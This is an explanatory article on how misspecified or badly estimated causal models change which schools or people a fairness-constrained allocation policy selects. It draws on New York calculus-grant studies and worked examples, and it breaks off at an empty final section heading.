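# How errors in causal models change the interventions chosen to reduce unfairness

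## What is a fairness-driven intervention policy, and what does it need from a causal model?

A fairness-driven intervention policy is a rule or list that assigns a scarce form of help to some people, schools or places to reduce an unfair difference between groups. Suppose a city has money to hire calculus teachers at a few of its high schools and wants to narrow a racial gap in who takes the SAT or ACT, the entrance exams for American colleges. *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated its method on this case. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) returned to it with New York records in which about 25% of students in three racial groups took the exams, compared with 40% in the group with the highest rate. The city can influence who takes the exams only by choosing which schools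 get teachers, so it needs a way to predict the effect of each choice.

Much of the research on algorithmic fairness concerns a different task, keeping a model's predictions from discriminating, which Kusner and colleagues call the discriminatory prediction problem. The modeller fully controls what has to be fair in that problem, because it is the prediction itself. What they call the discriminatory impact problem concerns an event in the world, and the decision is only one of its causes. A forecast of exam-taking could satisfy any fairness criterion without changing the gap in who takes the exam.

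Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use two parables to explain when a prediction is enough to choose an intervention. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, a person needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella plainly works and doesn't affect the weather. To decide whether to prescribe a drug, a physician needs to know how the patient would fare with it and without it, and no record contains both outcomes. Some social programmes are like the umbrella. If a large cash grant prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who receives it, predicting who is about to lose a home may be enough. Providing calculus teachers is more like prescribing the drug, because a course may help a great deal at one school and not at all at another where few students know enough algebra to take it.

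### A causal model of the schools

A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable comes about from its direct causes and from factors that nobody observed. A very small one for the schools could use neighbourhood wealth W, the amount of advanced teaching C, and exam-taking Y, all in arbitrary units:

W = N₁

C = W + N₂

Y = C + 5W + N₃

The N terms are independent unobserved influences, each with variance one. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) gives these equations with abstract variables, and the school interpretation is only an illustration.

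The matching causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, so here from W to C, W to Y and C to Y. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, stress that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow assumes there is no direct effect, whereas including one allows for an effect of any size, including none.

An intervention sets or shifts a variable from outside. When the city funds teachers, it replaces the equation for C with a value it chooses and leaves the other equations alone, so wealth no longer affects how much advanced teaching a school offers. A counterfactual describes what would have happened at a particular school if some variable had been different. For example, a school with W = 1, C = 1 and Y = 8 must have N₃ = 2. If it had offered one more unit of teaching, with everything else about the school unchanged,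 Y would have been 9. The same procedure applies, more controversially, to a protected attribute such as race, where the question is how the school would have done if its racial make-up had been different.

In this model, wealth confounds the relation between teaching and exam-taking because it raises both. An analyst with records of wealth can adjust for this by comparing schools of equal wealth. Without those records, the confounding is hidden, and the association between teaching and exam-taking differs from the effect of teaching by an unknown amount.

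Real schools also affect each other. If students may take calculus at a neighbouring school, one school's exam-taking depends on which other schools the city funds. Statisticians call this interference. A policy is a list z with a 1 for each funded school and a 0 for each unfunded one, where the number of 1s cannot exceed the budget. Because two neighbouring schools may serve the same students, the value of funding one depends on whether the other is funded. Without interference, a city that cared only about total exam-taking could fund the schools with the largest estimated gains.

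### Where the errors enter

Bynum and colleagues divide designing an intervention into three stages. The first is modelling, where the analyst draws the causal graph and chooses the form of the equations. The second is estimating the coefficients from data. The third is optimisation, where an algorithm searches the allocations within the budget for the one with the best predicted result.

An analyst can introduce wrong arrows when drawing the graph. For example, an analyst who forgets that students travel to neighbouring schools will omit the arrows between schools and underestimate the benefit of a teacher placed within reach of several of them. The functional form can also be wrong, even if the graph is right, because the graph shows which variables enter an equation but not how they combine. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with university admissions, where an equation that adds the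 effects of gender and department and one that multiplies them are both compatible with the same graph.

The functional form of a causal model can determine whether an intervention appears able to reduce unfairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Interventions for Fairness* that if the outcome is an effect of race plus an effect of the intervention, no allocation can shrink the advantage due to race. They attribute this to an ineffective kind of intervention. But a modeller who wrongly left out an interaction between race and the intervention would reach the same conclusion about an effective one. Wrong arrows and wrong functional form are both misspecification, which means that the model's assumptions don't match the real process, and more data of the same kind do not remove it.

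More data helps with noisy coefficients, though it can require a very large sample. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed a randomised experiment at New York community colleges on reminders to renew financial aid, with 25,167 students in 2017 and 40,638 in 2018. They compared their estimates of how much the reminder helped different students with actual outcomes and found slopes between 0.55 and 0.79, where a slope of one would mean well-calibrated estimates. Even with random assignment and samples of that size, they did not take the estimated magnitudes at face value.

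Hidden confounding biases effect estimates when the causal graph wrongly assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes. Liu and colleagues mention officials whose decisions depend partly on unrecorded impressions, such as a person's demeanour. In the schools example, an energetic principal could both secure a calculus course and push students towards the exams, so the coefficient on the course would partly measure the principal's effect. Random assignment removes this problem. Without it, the model rests on observational data and assumptions. Kusner and colleagues in 2018 took such a model as given to focus on the fairness measure.

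Mismeasured outcomes can undermine an intervention policy before anyone draws a causal graph. Bynum and colleagues use exam-taking as a measure of access to higher education, but write that they would want other measures too in a real programme. An optimiser given exam-taking as its target will favour allocations that raise exam-taking, whether or not more students reach college. Liu and colleagues describe a similar substitution in health systems, which have chosen patients for extra care by predicted cost because billing records contain costs and costs seem to track need. Group categories can also be flawed, as when a survey that offers only two genders hides any gap affecting people who fit neither.

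The search for the best allocation does not have to introduce new errors; Kusner and colleagues solved their allocation problem exactly. But it tends to concentrate the model's existing errors among the selected schools, because a school is more likely to be selected if the model overstates how much it would benefit.

### Fit and causal accuracy

A model's fit is how closely it reproduces the data it was fitted to, or held-out data of the same kind, while its causal accuracy is how closely it predicts what happens when someone intervenes. The three equations for the schools show how much the two can differ.

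Suppose the analyst has no record of wealth. In data from this model, teaching has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 7 with exam-taking, so one more unit of teaching is associated with 3.5 more units of exam-taking. A regression with that slope will predict exam-taking at new schools as well as any forecast from teaching alone can. But if the city adds a unit of teaching, exam-taking rises by only one unit, because the other 2.5 units in the slope come from wealth.

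No amount of checking on held-out schools would reveal this. The analyst can instead assume a strength for the missing cause's effect. If wealth has an effect b on exam-taking and is as strongly associated with teaching as it is here, the effect of teaching is 3.5 − b/2. Here b is a sensitivity parameter, a measure of how strongly the assumption of no hidden confounding may fail. If b ranges from 0 to 5, the effect of teaching has bounds of 1 and 3.5.

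Recording wealth would settle the matter only if the arrows were right. Weichwald and Peters set beside their equations a model with the arrow between the first two variables reversed, as though advanced courses drew wealthy families into the neighbourhood. Both versions generate exactly the same data on all three variables, but in the reversed one a unit of teaching raises exam-taking by 3.5, because part of its effect now runs through wealth. (Graphs that independence tests on observational data cannot tell apart are called equivalent graphs.)

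The example is not unusual. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem, restated in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine interventional or counterfactual quantities. Determining them also requires experiments or assumptions.

An optimiser needs an accurate causal model because every allocation it compares is an intervention. The reminder experiment gives some idea of how much benefit is lost by optimising on a good prediction of the wrong quantity. In 2017, reminding everybody raised the share of students who filed by the deadline from about 37% to 43%. With a budget for half the students, choosing those with the largest estimated effects would have achieved about 68% of that gain. Choosing those least likely to file on their own, who might seem to need the reminder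 most, would have achieved less than a third, which is worse than choosing at random.

The problem was that reminders did most for students already close to filing, not that the predictions of who would file were poor. Athey and colleagues describe those baseline predictions as straightforward to estimate, and their best policy used them as an input to a simple model of the reminder's effect, capturing around 75% of the gain. This evidence is good because it comes from random assignment, but it concerns total filing, not a gap between groups. It also suggests that the optimiser does not require full causal accuracy, since effect estimates with unreliable magnitudes still produced a useful ranking.

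### Errors about benefit and errors about fairness

An error in the causal model can change how beneficial a policy appears or which policies appear fair. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes fairness of the action from fairness of the outcome, and the effect of model errors on a fairness judgment depends on which is required. Anyone can check from the city's rule whether it treats two schools with the same record alike. Judging whether their students would end up with equal chances under that rule requires a prediction from the model, which is subject to all the model's errors.

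Kusner and colleagues judge fairness by counterfactual privilege, the part of a unit's expected outcome, under a given policy, that it owes to its protected attribute. They let the optimiser maximise total benefit on condition that no unit's privilege reaches a limit τ. Their 2018 paper has an equation for housing subsidies that carries over to schools with a change of units:

Y = X + 10Z + 5ZM + U

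Here X is a school's starting level, Z is 1 if the city funds a course there, M is 1 if the school is majority-white, and U is an unobserved influence that averages zero. A course adds 15 percentage points to exam-taking at a majority-white school and 10 at a majority-Black one. If the city can fund only one course and has no fairness condition, it chooses the majority-white school. But 5 of that school's 15 points are privilege, so a privilege limit of 4 points rules out that choice, and the course goes to the majority-Black school.

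An error in a coefficient may or may not change which school gets the course. If the analyst estimates the 10 as 7, the forecast of benefit is wrong for both schools, but privilege is still 5 and the same school gets the course. If the analyst instead estimates the 5 as 3, the majority-white school's privilege appears to be 3, which is within the limit, so that school gets the course. The ranking by benefit is the same in both cases, but the two-point error makes a forbidden policy look allowed. Errors about benefit alone can also matter, for instance if the city misjudges which of two majority-Black schools would gain more. The benefit lost by choosing the wrong one is the policy's regret.

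A wrong arrow in a causal model can reverse which group appears disadvantaged. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two causal models, only one of which has a direct arrow from gender to the outcome. At a cut-off of 0.70 on the outcome score, the counterfactual gap between women and men was −0.150 (women behind) in the model with the arrow and +0.037 (women slightly ahead) in the model without it.

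A trial that funds some schools at random and counts the exam-takers can expose an error about benefit. Errors about privilege are harder to catch. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in 2019 that the limit on privilege, in its general form, rests on assumptions that even randomised trials cannot test, because one has to know how a school's other features would have differed had its racial make-up been different. They propose leaving any feature that race influences out of the privilege calculation. Experiments could then estimate privilege in principle, but in practice nobody can assign a school its racial make-up at random.

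Bynum and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating race as a way of grouping people rather than as a cause. They measure disparity as the difference in outcomes between groups, and look for the allocation with the smallest predicted disparity. This approach needs no counterfactual about race, but it no longer separates the two kinds of error, because a model that overestimates a course's effect on one group also gets the disparity wrong.

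## How does an optimiser turn a causal model into a choice of who gets help?

An optimiser picks the list of grants with the best predicted result, so its choice depends on what "best" means. Kusner and colleagues maximise total exam-taking within a limit on privilege, while Bynum and colleagues minimise the gap between groups. When Bynum and colleagues ran both methods on the same schools, one list narrowed the gap and the other widened it.

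### Maximising benefit under a limit on privilege

Write Aᵢ for the protected attribute of school i, Xᵢ for its other recorded features, and z for the list of grants. Yᵢ(a, z) is the exam-taking that school i would have if its protected attribute were a and the city funded the schools in z. With a budget of b grants, Kusner and colleagues solve this problem:

maximise Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ]

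subject to Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ b, with each zᵢ equal to 0 or 1,

and E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] − E[Yᵢ(a′, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] < τ for every school i and every alternative a′.

The top line adds up expected exam-taking over all schools, given each school's records. The middle line is the budget. The last line limits counterfactual privilege, which is measured by comparing a school as it is with the same school under a different racial make-up, while keeping the list of grants the same.

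Very different outcomes can have the same total benefit, so an optimiser that maximises only the total can't choose between them. Kusner and colleagues give an example with one housing subsidy and two equally qualified people of different races. Whoever gets the subsidy moves away, which lowers property prices for the other. If the person from the majority race gets it, that person earns $100,000 and the other earns $10,000. If the other person gets it, the majority-race person earns $60,000 and the other earns $50,000. The total is $110,000 either way, so the optimiser needs a fairness condition to choose between the two allocations.

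The limit on privilege restricts what a school gains from its racial make-up but not what it loses. In the earlier example of two schools, a limit of 4 points sent the only calculus course to the majority-Black school. That school's privilege is −5, because it would have gained five points more with a different racial make-up. A limit on the absolute difference would treat −5 like +5, so neither school could get the course. Kusner and colleagues rejected the absolute version because it harms people already at a disadvantage.

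The method gives no guidance on what the limit τ should be. In their 2018 version, Kusner and colleagues suggest solving the problem for a range of limits and reporting how much each one reduces the total benefit. Some limits are too strict for any list to satisfy. For example, if race gives a school an advantage that no grant can alter, the optimiser can't return a list unless τ is larger than that advantage.

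Computing privilege can require much more of the causal model than computing benefit. If a school's racial make-up influences how many counsellors it employs, the analyst needs an equation for counsellors as well as one for exam-taking. Every other descendant of race, meaning every variable that race influences directly or indirectly, also needs an equation.

Kusner and colleagues avoid this by fitting two models of exam-taking. The objective uses a model with all the recorded features, which is safe because race keeps its real value there. The privilege limit uses a smaller model that leaves out the descendants of race, so the coefficient on race includes any advantage that runs through counsellors. The analyst then needs only the structural equation for the outcome. But according to the 2018 version, the analyst must still be able to remove any confounding between race and the outcome.

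### Searching the lists

There are more than 10³⁷ ways to choose which 25 of the 345 schools get a grant. Because of interference, the optimiser can't simply pick the 25 schools with the largest individual gains.

Kusner and colleagues rewrite the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The rewriting relies on only a few schools affecting any given school. If exam-taking at a school depends on grants to six schools (itself and five neighbours), there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of grants among them. Before the optimiser runs, the analyst uses the causal model to calculate expected exam-taking at each school under each pattern, which gives a table of 22,080 numbers for 345 schools. The optimiser uses only this table, however complicated the structural equation is.

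The program then has two sets of unknowns. The variable zᵢ records whether school i gets a grant, and hᵢⱼ records whether pattern j holds around school i. The objective is the sum of the table entries, each multiplied by its hᵢⱼ. Three conditions keep the patterns consistent with the grants:

- hᵢⱼ ≤ zₖ for every school k that pattern j marks as funded
- hᵢⱼ ≤ 1 − zₖ for every school k that pattern j marks as unfunded
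- Σⱼ hᵢⱼ = 1 for every school i

Once the z values are all 0 or 1, the first two conditions force hᵢⱼ to zero for every pattern that disagrees with the list, and the last condition sets the remaining pattern to 1. The privilege limit fits into the same program, with a second table calculated for each counterfactual racial make-up. Any other fairness rule written as an equation or inequality, such as parity between groups, fits too.

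The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time to solve it grows exponentially with the number of schools. In practice, Kusner and colleagues solved every setting in under five minutes with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, though each solution is exact only for the table used as input.

### The schools equation

For the New York study, Kusner and colleagues describe each school by a vector a, the proportions of its students who are Black, Hispanic and white. Expected exam-taking at school i is

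E[Yᵢ(a, z)] = (α·a) × max s(i, j) Cⱼ(z) + (β·a) × max s(i, j) pⱼ + (γ·a) fᵢ + θ·a

where both maxima run over the funded schools j in N(i), the set containing school i and its five nearest neighbours.

The first term is the effect of calculus. Cⱼ(z) is 1 if school j gets a grant, because the authors assume that a funded school will certainly offer the course. The similarity s(i, j) is the inverse of the distance between schools i and j, so a course further away counts for less. Only the largest value counts, so if a school has funded neighbours with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, its students benefit as though the 0.8 school were the only one. The coefficient α has a separate value for each racial group, so this term is the interaction between race and the intervention that the privilege limit depends on.

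The second term does the same for Advanced Placement and International Baccalaureate classes (other college-level courses), with pⱼ equal to 1 if school j offers them. In the third term, fᵢ is the number of full-time counsellors at school i. The last term, θ·a, is the part of the predicted level of exam-taking that depends only on the school's racial make-up.

Each piece of this equation is a modelling choice that could reasonably have gone another way:

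- Students can use courses at exactly five other schools. A sixth school just down the road has no effect, and a distant fifth one does.
- Benefit falls with straight inverse distance, which takes no account of subway lines. A school's distance to itself is zero, so the modeller has to pick a value for its own similarity, and that value sets how much a school's own course is worth compared with a neighbour's.
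- A second course nearby adds nothing, which rules out any benefit from less crowded classes. It also pushes the optimiser to spread grants across the map.
- No school starts with a calculus course. The optimiser begins from an empty list, so a grant to a school that already teaches calculus counts as a full gain.
- Existing Advanced Placement classes count only at schools that receive a grant. Bynum and colleagues dropped this condition in their version because the grant pays for calculus and nothing else.

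The values of α, β, γ and θ come from a maximum-likelihood fit to records of which schools already had which courses. The estimated effect of a grant therefore comes from comparing schools that chose to teach calculus with schools that did not, so the confounding described earlier could bias it.

To measure a school's privilege, Kusner and colleagues compare it with three hypothetical versions of itself, in which the students are all Black, all Hispanic or all white. The equation is linear in the racial proportions, so the school's predicted exam-taking is a weighted average of the predictions for these three versions. Its largest privilege is this average minus the lowest of the three predictions.

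Suppose a school is 60% white and 40% Black, leaving aside the Hispanic version. The model predicts that 42% of students would take the exam in an all-white version of the school and 37% in an all-Black version. The school's own prediction is 40%, which is 3 points above the all-Black version's, and this gap is its privilege. A grant for a calculus course would raise the two versions' predictions to 50% and 40%. The school's own prediction would rise to 46% and its privilege to 6 points, so a limit of 5 points would forbid the grant. An all-Black school with the same predictions would gain only 3 points from the course, but it could have the grant because it has no privilege to limit.

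The limit also covers more than the effect of the grant. In the example, half of the 6 points were there before the city did anything. Because a course at one school raises exam-taking at its neighbours, a grant to a majority-Black school can push a mostly white school nearby over the limit.

As written, the equation keeps counsellors and Advanced Placement classes at their recorded levels when a school's racial make-up changes, which assumes that racial make-up affects neither. If schools with more white students have more counsellors because of their racial make-up, the limit does not cover this part of their advantage.

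### Which schools got the grants

Kusner and colleagues ran the optimiser on 345 New York high schools with a budget of 25 grants. Without a privilege limit, all but two of the grants went to majority-white schools, many of them in lower Manhattan and Brooklyn. Those schools received most of the grants because the fitted equation predicted larger gains there, and the objective favours larger predicted gains regardless of students' race.

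With a strict limit of τ = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points of exam-taking, the grants went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools whose predicted benefit came from factors other than race. As the limit loosened, majority-Hispanic schools at first gained grants and then lost them to majority-white schools. At τ = 0.097, grants went to more majority-white schools than at 0.034, fewer majority-Hispanic schools and about the same number of majority-Black schools. Staten Island also received more grants.

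The 2018 version of the study gives some idea of how much these details depend on the form of the equation. Kusner and colleagues used the same 345 schools and the same budget, but labelled each school with its majority race instead of using racial proportions, and let existing Advanced Placement classes count whether or not a school had a grant. Without the fairness limit, all 25 grants went to majority-white schools. When they loosened the limit from 0.046 to 0.084, majority-Black schools lost grants and majority-Hispanic schools kept about as many as before. Only one majority-Black school, on Staten Island, still received a grant.

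The main finding holds in both versions, with nearly all the grants going to majority-white schools when there is no limit. The versions differ on which disadvantaged group loses grants as the limit loosens. This is not a controlled comparison, because the values of τ also differ. Neither version of the equation is obviously wrong, so a city using the method would have had to choose between them on judgement, and its choice would have moved grants between Black and Hispanic students.

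### Minimising disparity instead

Bynum and colleagues call their approach impact remediation because it starts from a gap that has already been measured. They split each school's outcome by racial category, because the help goes to schools but the gap is between racial categories. Yᵢₖ is the fraction of students in group k at school i who take the exams, and each group has its own equation and coefficients.

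The equations have nearly the same terms as before, including the school's racial proportions, but the proportions now serve only to improve the prediction. Race itself has no node in the causal graph, so the method avoids the debate over whether race can be a cause. The equations also account for existing calculus courses, so a grant to a school that already has one has no effect.

The predicted rate for a group across the city is an average over schools, weighted by how many students of that group attend each:

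μₖ(z) = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ nᵢₖ E[Yᵢₖ(z)]

Disparity is the sum of the absolute gaps between groups:

δ(z) = Σ |μₖ(z) − μₗ(z)|, over all pairs of groups k and l

The optimiser uses the same kind of mixed-integer program to choose the list that makes δ(z) smallest within the budget. The framework also lets an analyst minimise the gaps inside each school, count only how far each group falls short of a minimum rate, or find the smallest budget that lifts every group above that minimum.

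The study covers 490 schools, seven racial categories and a budget of 100 grants. For comparison, Bynum and colleagues ran the earlier method on these schools, once with no privilege limit and once with the tightest limit that any list could satisfy. That limit was 0.567, or almost 57 percentage points of exam-taking, which restricts very little. It is probably so loose because the method now compares each school with seven single-race versions of itself, including one in which every student is Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, far from any school in the data.

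Seven groups form 21 pairs, so dividing δ by 21 gives the average gap between two groups, in percentage points. The last two columns show the relative changes in exam-taking for all students and for group G (students of two or more races).

| Grants chosen by | Disparity δ | Average gap | All students | Group G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grants | 1.429 | 6.80 points | 0 | 0 |
| Remediation | 1.386 | 6.60 points | +0.66% | −1.35% |
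| Remediation with a no-harm rule | 1.394 | 6.64 points | +0.85% | 0 |
| Earlier method, τ = 0.567 | 1.435 | 6.83 points | +0.95% | +0.43% |
| Earlier method, no limit | 1.435 | 6.83 points | +0.97% | +0.47% |

Remediation lowers disparity, while the earlier method raises it slightly but produces more exam-taking overall. White students' exam-taking rises by about 1.5% under the earlier method and by 0.4% under remediation.

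But all of these differences are small. Funding a fifth of the city's schools cuts the average gap by a fifth of a percentage point, which is 3% of the gap. Bynum and colleagues report no confidence interval, standard error or bootstrap for any of these figures, and they leave a sensitivity analysis to later work. The ranking of the methods also carries little information if, as seems to be the case, the same equations chose the remediation list and scored it, because no other list within the budget can have a lower δ under those equations.

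The published figures allow a rough check on the size of the error. The observed exam-taking rates for the seven groups run from 24.3% to 40.0%, and putting them into the formula for δ gives about 1.51. The fitted equations give a disparity of 1.429 without any grants. If the observed rates weight schools by their students, as the formula does, the equations understate the existing disparity by about 0.08, nearly twice the reduction that remediation is supposed to achieve. Some of this error may cancel when the optimiser compares two lists, because it affects both, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

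Remediation raises exam-taking by 5.3% in group F (American Indian or Alaska Native students), by 1.8% in group A (Black students), and by less than half a percent in every other group that gains. Applying these changes to the observed rates suggests that group F accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall in δ. The formula gives every group the same weight whatever its size, and American Indian students are a small group in New York. Each group's equation has 28 coefficients (four terms with seven racial proportions each), and the data for group F's coefficients come from few students. Group F's large gain could therefore reflect either an unusually effective way to help these students or an unusually large error in their equation.

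### The loss to group G

Under plain remediation, exam-taking falls by 1.35% among students of two or more races. The equation for this group must therefore give calculus a negative effect at some schools. A new calculus course seems unlikely to stop anyone from taking the SAT, but noise or confounding could easily produce a negative estimate. Bynum and colleagues say that understanding the loss would require a full analysis of the model's fit and coefficients.

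The optimiser accepts the loss because a small drop in group G's rate doesn't change δ. Group G has the fourth-highest observed rate of the seven groups, so a small drop moves it closer to the three groups below it and further from the three above, and the changes cancel. A loss to the group with the highest rate would even count as an improvement under δ.

The no-harm rule adds the condition that no group's predicted rate may fall:

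μₖ(z) − μₖ(0) ≥ 0 for every group k

Here μₖ(0) is the rate with no grants. The rule shrinks the reduction in disparity from 0.043 to 0.035, but overall exam-taking rises by more than it does without the rule. However, the rule prevents only harm that the model predicts. If the negative effect on group G was an error, the rule steered grants away from schools for no reason. If the model omits a real harm to some other group, the rule will allow it.

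Bynum and colleagues also ran remediation with 14 groups, splitting each racial category by gender. The schools, the budget and the intervention stayed the same, but the list of 100 schools changed noticeably. Among the schools that appeared on only one list, those from the 14-group version reached a larger share of female students and a different share of Black students. They rightly take this to show that the recommendation depends on which groups one considers. But splitting the groups also means estimating twice as many equations, each from less data, so some of the change may be estimation noise. We can't tell how much without error estimates for the two lists.

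### Learning a rule instead of a list

Both New York studies produce a list for a fixed set of schools. An agency that handles a stream of new cases needs a rule that takes a person's record and returns a decision. Policy-learning researchers fit such rules to past data and have built fairness into them in several ways.

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) uses the example of a child-welfare hotline whose staff decide which calls deserve a visit. Race might affect the decision directly, which is clearly unacceptable. It might also be associated with behaviour that predicts abuse, and some people would accept an effect that runs through such behaviour. Policymakers and experts first mark which causal paths from race are unfair. The method then finds the probability distribution closest to the data in which the effects along those paths are zero, or close to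 zero within a set tolerance, and learns the best decision rule for that "fair world".

New callers come from the real world, not the fair distribution, so the rule can't directly use their recorded race or the variables that carry its permitted effects. It has to average over these variables or replace them with values drawn from the fair distribution, which loses information. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and two decisions per case, the unrestricted rules achieved expected outcomes of 7.2 and 7.6, depending on the learning method. The fair rules achieved 6.1 and 6.3. Both kinds did better than the decisions already in the data, which achieved 4.8.

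Nabi and colleagues prove that the constraints will hold in the resulting distribution however decisions affect outcomes, which is useful because a policymaker can't control the outcome. But the proof assumes that the causal graph is known, and an analyst who draws the wrong arrows will constrain the wrong paths. The estimates of the path effects are also reliable only if the statistical models behind them are correct.

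The choice of objective can matter as much as the graph. Nabi and colleagues applied their method to records of 5,278 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The data contained no measure of benefit, so they invented one, in which a parameter θ sets how bad it is to release someone who reoffends. For most values of θ, the racial gap in incarceration was smaller under the fair rule than under the unrestricted rule, but it did not close. Above θ = 3, both rules would have jailed more people than were jailed in the records.

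Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, assume that there is no hidden confounding and that every kind of person had some chance of receiving either decision, rather than relying on a full causal graph. Their method can require a decision rule to treat people alike whatever their protected attribute, which they call action fairness. It can also require the groups' average outcomes to lie within a set distance of each other, or maximise the average outcome of whichever group does worst.

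In their simulated lending data, these requirements led to very different outcomes. An unrestricted rule gave the worse-off group an average outcome of 0.74 and the better-off group 1.46. Action fairness alone left the better-off group at about 1.45 but cut the worse-off group to 0.01. Adding the worst-group objective brought both groups to 0.73, which is roughly what the worse-off group had under the unrestricted rule and half of what the better-off group had.

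Frauen and colleagues also prove that the worst-group objective does not really restrict a rule that may use the protected attribute, because such a rule can already do the best possible for each group separately. This holds only because their problem has no budget. When the city has 25 grants, each grant to one group leaves fewer for the others. Neither their method nor the one by Nabi and colleagues includes a budget or interference between people, so neither could replace the school allocation without changes.

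The differences between the rules are smaller on real data. Frauen and colleagues used records from an experiment in Oregon that offered free health insurance to about 30,000 low-income adults, and scored each rule by its estimated effect on medical costs. For men, the group that benefited less, the values lay between 0.093 and 0.101 across the four rules, with reported spreads of up to 0.011, which is too much variation to rank the rules for men.

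A rule can also treat everyone alike and still have unequal effects. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision-maker intentionally relies on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a policy has unjustified unequal effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Idan and Li (2025), in *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, illustrate the difference with a company that offers grocery coupons to Black and non-Black customers at equal rates. If the grocer has few shops in Black neighbourhoods, Black customers will be less likely to use the coupons.

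The method trains a neural network to predict each person's outcome with and without the intervention, and adds a penalty when the predicted outcomes differ between groups. In data from a door-to-door canvassing campaign, the penalty cut the imbalance in outcomes between age groups from 0.19 to 0.04 with no loss of overall benefit. In a marketing dataset, it cut the imbalance between men and women from 0.26 to 0.06, while overall benefit fell from 0.60 to 0.59.

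These results suggest that fairness of impact can require little sacrifice, but only up to a point. Idan and Li warn that a heavy enough penalty makes the predictions less accurate, and that disparity then starts to rise again.

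## How large must an estimation error be to change the choice?

Suppose the causal graph and the form of every equation are correct, and only the parameter estimates are wrong. Whether the optimiser still finds the best policy then depends on how large the errors are and how much better that policy is than the alternatives.

### A lead of twice the error

Write V(z) for the true value of policy z and V̂(z) for its estimate, and suppose every estimate is within e of the truth. Let z* be the best policy and ẑ the one the optimiser picks. Then

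V(z*) ≤ V̂(z*) + e ≤ V̂(ẑ) + e ≤ V(ẑ) + 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because ẑ has the highest estimate. So regret is at most 2e. If the true value of z* exceeds that of every other policy by more than 2e, the optimiser must pick z*, since any other pick would have a regret above 2e. In practice nobody knows the true values, but if the highest estimate exceeds every other estimate by more than 2e, the policy with that estimate is the best.

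In the worst case, the best policy's estimate is too low by e and a rival's is too high by e. An error that shifts every estimate by the same amount does not change the choice, so an equation can predict the level of exam-taking badly and still rank the lists correctly.

Suppose a city chooses K schools and there is no interference. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) shows that if each school's estimated gain is within ε of its true gain, regret, the total gain lost by not choosing the best K schools, is at most 2Kε. With 25 grants and estimates accurate to within 2 percentage points, the chosen schools could gain up to 4 points less, on average, than the best 25 would have.

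Disparity is more sensitive to errors than total benefit because it adds up gaps between many pairs of groups. With seven groups, suppose the estimated rates of the top three are too high by e and those of the bottom three are too low by e. The nine gaps between top and bottom groups are too wide by 2e, and the middle group's six gaps are too wide by e, so the disparity is too high by 24e. The disparities with and without the grants could both be wrong by this much, in opposite directions. The 0.043 reduction that Bynum and colleagues reported for New York is therefore certain to be a real improvement only if every group's rate is accurate to within about 0.09 of a percentage point in both cases. Errors that are the same with and without the grants largely cancel, which makes the requirement less strict. But even if the existing rates were known exactly, the predicted changes would have to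 be accurate to within about 0.18 of a point.

### One booth and two universities

Bynum and colleagues also give a fictitious example that is small enough to check by hand. A hiring committee can host one career-fair booth, at university 1 or university 2, and wants two gender groups to apply at similar rates. Students may attend either fair, so a booth at one university also affects the other. The committee's causal model predicts these application rates:

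| | No booth | Booth at university 1 | Booth at university 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, university 1 (100 students) | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Group A, university 2 (75 students) | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Group B, university 1 (150 students) | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Group B, university 2 (100 students) | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| All of group A | 7.9% | 15.7% | 15.0% |
| All of group B | 16.0% | 24.0% | 21.0% |
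| Gap | 8.1 points | 8.3 points | 6.0 points |

The disparity is about 0.083 with a booth at university 1 and 0.060 with a booth at university 2, so the booth goes to university 2.

University 1 has 60% of group B's students, so an error in their predicted rate has a large effect on the gap. Suppose that with a booth at university 1, 26.2% of them would apply instead of the predicted 30%. The gap would then be 6.0 points whichever university got the booth. If the true rate is any lower, the booth should have gone to university 1, unless the rate is so low that group B falls well behind group A. An error of about 0.04 in one of the eight estimates is enough to reverse the choice. Errors of this size are hard to avoid. If the committee estimated the 30% from a similar fair with 150 students, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.037 from sampling alone.

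Smaller errors, of just under 0.006 each, are enough to reverse the choice if all eight estimates are wrong in the most damaging directions.

At a true rate of 26.2%, the two locations are equally good, so regret is zero. Below that, the regret from choosing university 2 grows as the true rate falls. If the booth had no effect on group B at university 1, placing it there would leave a gap of only 2.3 points, and choosing university 2 instead would make the gap 3.7 points wider.

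The committee's objective also determines which way an error pushes the choice. The committee was minimising a gap, so overestimating the booth's benefit to group B, which already applies more, made university 1 look worse. A committee that wanted the most applicants would choose university 1, where the forecast is about 88 applicants compared with 79. The same overestimate would make university 1 look better to that committee. An error of about 0.058 would be needed to reverse its choice.

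### Errors in a fairness limit

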